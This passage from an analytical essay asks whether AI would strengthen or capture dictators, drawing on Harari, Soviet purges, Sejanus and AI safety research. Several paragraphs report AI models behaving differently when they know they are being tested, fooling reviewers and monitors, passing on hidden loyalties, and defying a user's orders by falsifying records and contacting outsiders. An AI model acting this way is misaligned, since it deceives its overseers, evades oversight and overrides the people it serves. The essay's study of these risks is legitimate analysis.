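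A ruler can also correct what he finds. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents devised retraining methods for ten known alignment failures. The best method for deception worked on new tests and on a model 4.5 times larger, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. In a January 2026 study, Anthropic found that audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. According to *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test for it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, writes that he considers most current models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

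A ruler would still have to trust the tests. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment because it had realised it was being tested. Yezhov, too, would have passed any test that he knew Stalin was watching. AI reviewers help somewhat, but they can be fooled. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs sometimes write up failed work so persuasively that a reviewer believes it succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer has been told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. In the break-ins, Mythos 5's written reasoning similarly persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors that the environment was simulated.

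Looking inside the model would avoid some of this, but researchers cannot yet read a model the way Beria read the inventory of Yezhov's archive. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that models' written reasoning will become a poorer guide as they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that work on Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations.

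Still, a ruler who did find a loyal model could keep it, whereas a loyal police chief grows old or starts to worry about his successor. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a computer can store a complicated set of values exactly, repair copying errors and keep copies in many places. A regime could then restore its trusted model whenever the working version drifted. They think only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could disturb an institution built this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts the lock-in of values and AI-enabled autocracy among the dangers that could remain even if AI systems did what people wanted.

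A stored model keeps any faults that the tests missed. A frozen model would also face more and more situations unlike those in its training, where its trained behavior is least reliable. If the regime retrained the model to keep up, the regime would have to establish the model's loyalty again.

### Keeping a chatbot to the official line

To avoid Harari's other problem, the dissident chatbot, Russian engineers would want a model that knows Russia's constitution but never applies it. Kutasov and colleagues treat something similar as a failure, warning that a model may memorise Claude's constitution without internalising it. That result might suit a Russian ministry, but the team's experiments suggest that a model that has learned the right answers without the reasons will be less dependable on new questions.

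A regime can partly make up for this by filtering what the chatbot writes. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, it refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. On some subjects users watched it begin an answer and then replace it with an apology, which suggests that a filter was blocking answers the training had not prevented. DeepSeek had less control over copies of the model run by others, since it had published the model for anyone to download. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version that answered the forbidden questions.

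This kind of filter can detect a forbidden subject, but not whether an AI has compiled a list of suspects honestly. So a state could have well-behaved chatbots and still know little about the loyalty of its police AI.

A model may also turn against its user because it disapproves of what he is doing. Lynch and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 access to the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run the model sent investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In another it passed the facts to a lawyer and later warned the investors while Marcus was away, although he had told it to stop. A model working for a secret police would have much worse conduct to object to than a hidden payment.

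### Is replacing a model a purge?

Replacing a model removes a suspect, as a purge does, but it does not frighten the models that remain. That may not matter, since training is supposed to take the place of fear. The greater difficulty is finding a successor without the same fault. Beria was Yezhov's enemy and had every reason to expose him, but a new model from the same engineers, trained in much the same way, has no such reason to expose its predecessor. The four break-ins involved four different Claude models, and the newer ones did better in the replication but did not stop altogether. Buying from a rival company might help with some faults, but in the laboratory scenario models from all six developers sometimes overrode their operators.

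Copies of a model also share its faults from the start. Yezhov needed Dagin to agree before he could try to replace the Kremlin guards, and each man Yezhov approached might have reported him. If a police force consists of thousands of copies of one model, a disloyal model may not need to recruit anyone.

Stalin could also take his time because Beria was already working in the secret police and learning the job. Veitch expects AI to become increasingly hard to withdraw as states build it into their basic functions. In the invented example, a ruler who still has an able, frightened chief should give up the AI once x passes 6%. If he has let his human police decay until only the weak chief is left, at 11%, he should keep the AI until x passes 10%.

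## Could an AI gain control of the dictator who relies on it?

Harari illustrates how an algorithm could take power with the human example of Sejanus, who commanded the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's own troops in Rome. In 26 CE the emperor Tiberius left the city and soon settled on the island of Capri. He governed by letter and never returned to Rome. The historian Tacitus, writing about ninety years later, says Sejanus had encouraged the move because he would then decide who could visit the emperor, and because soldiers carried most of the letters. Harari concludes that power lies where the channels of information meet. In his telling, they met in Sejanus, who therefore became the real ruler, with Tiberius as his puppet.

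Sejanus had also earned Tiberius's trust. During a dinner in a cave on the coast, rocks fell from the roof and most of the guests ran, but Sejanus shielded the emperor with his body until help came. Tacitus says that Tiberius then believed even his most ruinous advice, taking him for a man with no thought of himself. A ruler would trust an AI in the same way if it had stopped two or three assassins, and he would have good evidence for doing so.

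In Harari's account, Tiberius escaped through a second channel, an officer named Macro. In October of 31 CE, the emperor secretly gave Macro command of the Guard and sent him to Rome with a letter for the Senate. According to the historian Cassius Dio, Macro told Sejanus that the letter would grant him new powers. Once Sejanus had gone in to hear it, Macro promised the guards outside a reward, sent them back to their barracks, and replaced them with the night watch. The long, rambling letter ended by calling for Sejanus's arrest, and he was dead by nightfall. Macro inherited his position and, Harari writes, had Tiberius killed in 37 CE.

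The ancient sources disagree about who warned Tiberius and how he died. Josephus credits the warning to Antonia, the emperor's sister-in-law, who sent a trusted slave to Capri with a letter. If that is right, Macro acted on the information but did not supply it. Tacitus says that Tiberius unexpectedly rallied and Macro then ordered him smothered under a heap of bedclothes. Cassius Dio says Caligula killed him with Macro's help. Suetonius reports several rumours of murder, but also an account in which Tiberius got out of bed, collapsed and died. Josephus says he died of illness. Tiberius was 77, so murder is possible but far from established.

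Calling Tiberius a "puppet" also seems too strong, since he could destroy Sejanus, his guard commander, with one letter. But Suetonius says that Tiberius waited on a cliff for signals from the mainland, with ships ready in case he had to flee, so he evidently did not know whether the letter would work. It worked because the guards were separate people from Sejanus, and Macro could pay them to go home. A ruler whose AI both read his letters and ran his guards would have no separate guards to pay off.

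### How lies reach the ruler

A dictator might give an AI this position because the human channels are already so bad. The mathematician Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models what happens to a ruler whose advisers are afraid to bring bad news. One quantity, v, is the gap between the real state of the country and the ruler's plan, for example in millions of tonnes of grain. Another, e, is the part of the gap that the advisers hide. The ruler sees only v − e, and he corrects in proportion to what he sees:

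dv = α(e − v) dt + σ dW

Here α is the strength of his correction, and the last term stands for bad weather and other shocks. Suppose the harvest is 10 million tonnes short and the advisers hide 9 million of it. With Putkaradze's value for α, 0.5 per month, the ruler pushes production up at a rate of half a million tonnes a month. With honest figures, he would have pushed it up at a rate of five million tonnes a month.

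In the main version of the model, the lie can grow but never shrink. An adviser who suddenly told the truth would seem to be announcing a new disaster, and the ruler would dismiss him or worse. Control therefore works for only a few months to a year. After that, the real gap grows with the lie, but the gap the ruler sees stays small, so he still thinks the government is doing a reasonable job. Consulting ten advisers does not prevent this, because the country then drifts with the average of their lies.

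Putkaradze fits the model to the difference between official Soviet grain figures and Western estimates from 1928 to 1940. The match is good, but the parameters come from the same data, and the fit assumes that Stalin more or less believed the official figures. The result is evidence that the model can describe such a history, but weaker evidence that fear caused the difference.

The equation can also describe somebody like Sejanus, though Putkaradze does not use it that way. Suppose an informant holds e at a chosen value. Within a few months the real gap moves to that value, while the ruler sees a gap of about zero. The ruler has given every order himself, but those orders have taken the country where the informant wanted.

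An AI appears to offer an e of zero. It could count fields in satellite pictures and compare them with rail freight and bank payments, and it would have no career to protect. This appeals to a ruler who knows that his officials lie. But when he later wants to check the AI, he has only those officials to do it.

### What an AI can learn in a censored country

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma" that repression degrades the data an AI learns from, and that harsher repression degrades it more. The records of a repressive country contain few traces of opposition, so a system trained on them is poor at recognising it.

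An AI that measures opposition by counting online posts could badly mislead a ruler. Suppose a fifth of a province opposes him and one opponent in twenty admits it online. The AI will find 1 percent opposed. If only one opponent in two hundred admits it after a wave of arrests, the AI will report that opposition has fallen to 0.1 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. A better system would correct for fear, but it would need an independent measure of what people are hiding.

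In "Spirals of Delusion", a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that an AI trained on what people dare to say will tend to repeat the ruler's own beliefs to him. He may mistake this for independent confirmation and act on it, and the next round of data will then fit his beliefs even better. They think AI harms democracies differently, by worsening polarisation.

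Both arguments apply better to opinions than to grain, because a harvest can be measured without asking anyone. Even with opinions, a microphone in a kitchen will pick up things that people would never post. But a dictator most wants to know who is loyal, and there the AI faces much of Wintrobe's dilemma. An AI that is wrong about loyalty has not captured the ruler, since nobody is controlling him, but he may be no better off. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a conversation with the magazine *Noema*, Harari describes a "Leninist AI" that takes in all the country's information, sooner or later makes some terrible mistake, and has no self-correcting mechanism around it.

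### Police and soldiers who cannot refuse

There is a strong case that AI would make a dictator freer than any ruler before him. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus. If a government treats those people too badly, or harms the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. Automation weakens both restraints. Ceauşescu's soldiers abandoned him, but an automated army would have done so only if it malfunctioned.

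Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials do not form independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction, "if successfully controlled". The disagreement with Harari is mostly over whether that condition holds. If the AI officials are controlled, the ruler has removed the kind of insiders who brought down two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count, and crowds have lost their best hope, that soldiers would join them. If control fails, the ruler has also removed everyone who might have rescued him, as the guards who took Macro's money did for Tiberius.

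The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the ruler would stay in charge even if the machines were obedient. Officials may come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Humans could still review the decisions, but they might need more AI to do so. The state could then drift towards whatever keeps it running, while the people at the top approve things they do not understand. This could happen without anyone plotting it or any AI wanting power. Kulveit and colleagues mostly have the public in mind, but the argument also applies to a dictator.

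An automated police force would probably protect the ruler from a coup this year, though, whereas the drift might take decades, and an elderly ruler may not live to see it. Foreign rivals add to the pressure to adopt AI. In the *Noema* interview, Harari advises today's autocrats, "Don't rush to embrace AI", but a ruler whose neighbours are automating their armies would find that hard to follow.

### Stalin's purge with a computer

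*The Great Terror on steroids* (2025), an article in *Frontiers in Political Science* by a researcher at Lusófona University in Porto, imagines the Great Terror with AI, using the purge of supposed Trotskyists in the party that began in July 1936. The only change to the history is that Stalin's officials have a present-day tool for predictive policing, which forecasts who is likely to commit a crime. The tool is a neural network trained on thousands of files on communists around the world, each labelled by whether the person stayed obedient to the party leadership in a crisis.

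The tool could have covered every party member, whereas the real purge began with lists of suspects. It would also have eliminated most interrogations. In the real purge, prisoners named accomplices under torture, and the police arrested those accomplices, who then named others. The author expects that without this chain there would have been much less terror in total.

The tool's selections would still have been fairly random. Party members lied in the autobiographies they wrote for their files, and local leaders doctored records to hide dissent. Foreign parties might once have marked people as disloyal for supporting Stalin too early. Files from abroad would not have recorded resentment over the forced collectivisation of Soviet farms, which was probably a better sign of disloyalty than most. The tool could only measure how closely a person resembled others who had rebelled under different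 conditions.

The tool might not have calmed Stalin either, and the author thinks his paranoia could still have disrupted the whole process. His officials could not have explained to him why it picked one man and not another, and he might have accused them of hiding behind a machine. He might also have suspected enemies in the NKVD of altering a few details in the files so that the tool would clear their friends.

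*The Great Terror on steroids* ends with the conjecture that Stalin's leadership would probably have preferred a purge carried out by people, because a computer would have picked the victims without making anyone an accomplice. The real purge forced ordinary party members to watch and denounce one another, which mobilised them behind Stalin. Those who came through it shared responsibility for his crimes and felt something like gratitude for having survived. By March 1939 more than a quarter of the party had joined within the past two years.

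The author calls this speculation. Still, it identifies a drawback that Harari's dilemma leaves out, because accomplices have reason to defend the ruler, whose fall might expose them. But mobilisation mattered to Stalin partly because he expected a great war that millions of people would have to fight. A ruler with automated weapons would have less use for mobilisation. The imagined tool is also far simpler than the AI Harari worries about. It sorts files and could not deceive Stalin or carry out a plan of its own.

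### Who would be the new Yagoda?

The people who train the AI may also want power themselves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). One of their main concerns is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the state but serves someone who had access to its training. If that system helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. They also discuss open loyalty, where a head of state has military AI built to obey him personally.

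A dictator would want an AI that is openly loyal to him and fear one that is secretly loyal to someone else. He would need engineers to make a model loyal to him, but anyone who can do that can probably make it loyal to somebody else, and he could not tell the difference by watching it work. Yagoda is a better comparison for these engineers than for the AI, because they have families, they can be frightened, and a ruler can set rival teams to inspect each other's work, much as Stalin set Yezhov to watch Yagoda.

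Stalin ended Yagoda's influence over the police by having him shot, but killing an engineer would not remove a hidden loyalty from his model. The model might also contain instructions for what to do after the engineer's death, and the ruler would have lost the person best able to find the loyalty. Stalin could fill the NKVD with party men who had a month's training because interrogating prisoners took little skill. He was more careful with his aircraft designers and nuclear physicists, although he imprisoned some of the designers and made them work in custody.

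Many dictators would have to buy their AI from foreign companies, whose leaders they could not arrest as Stalin arrested Yagoda. Democracies also worry about suppliers' control over the AI they use. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

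The appeals court based its decision on the ability to influence the models and did not require an act of sabotage. A dictator would reason the same way, but with less patience. Seizing the company would give him its engineers and computers, but he would still have to find out what the models had already learned.

### Are dictators the weakest point?

In chapter 10 of *Nexus*, Harari calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". He told Spotmedia that an AI which learned to manipulate an American president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and campaigning organisations, while in a dictatorship it would face only one man. He told *Noema* that manipulating a paranoid Putin would be "like stealing candy from a baby".

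The advantage of having many institutions depends on their independence from one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning over any one person or body it advises, including a dictator. If it must win over five independent institutions, its chance is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 percent. But if all five get their analysis from the same model and rely on it in the same way, the chance could rise towards 30 percent. A democracy whose courts, newspapers and ministries all consult the same two or three AI companies may therefore have less protection than its constitution suggests.

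There is other evidence that democratic safeguards around AI can be weak. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six surveillance and targeting systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian use in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected sharp differences between the two. These features included human oversight that failed because users did not comply with it, and security agencies whose systems faced no formal outside review. The study concerns governments misusing AI, so it provides little direct evidence about how an AI might exploit a government, but an AI that was gathering power would benefit from the same gaps.

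Harari may also underestimate how much paranoia protects a ruler. In 1935 Yezhov wrote a manuscript claiming that Trotsky's followers were plotting with foreign powers across the Soviet Union. According to *The Great Terror on steroids*, Stalin dismissed it as far-fetched and told him to close the investigation into Kirov's murder. Stalin changed his mind only in the summer of 1936, after Yezhov had produced a spy's confession and war had broken out in Spain, which Comintern reports partly blamed on anti-Stalinist communists. Yezhov therefore needed more than a year and some luck to persuade a very suspicious man of a conspiracy that suited him. An AI could be more patient and better informed than Yezhov, but manipulating Stalin still looks harder than taking "candy from a baby".

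The most serious objection is that an AI able to outwit a head of state would probably exist inside a private company in a democracy before any dictator had a copy. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. Such an AI would not need to win over Putin if it could influence the training of its successors or the company's decisions. A company is also organised more like an autocracy than like the United States, with a chief executive at the top and most of the courts and journalists outside it.

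Harari's claim holds up better once such a system is for sale or free to download, because a dictator could then give it command of his police, and perhaps his missiles, without asking anyone. How much this mattered to the rest of the world would depend on the country. An AI that gained control of Russia's ruler would also gain thousands of nuclear warheads, while one that controlled the ruler of a small state without nuclear weapons would gain only his government and police.
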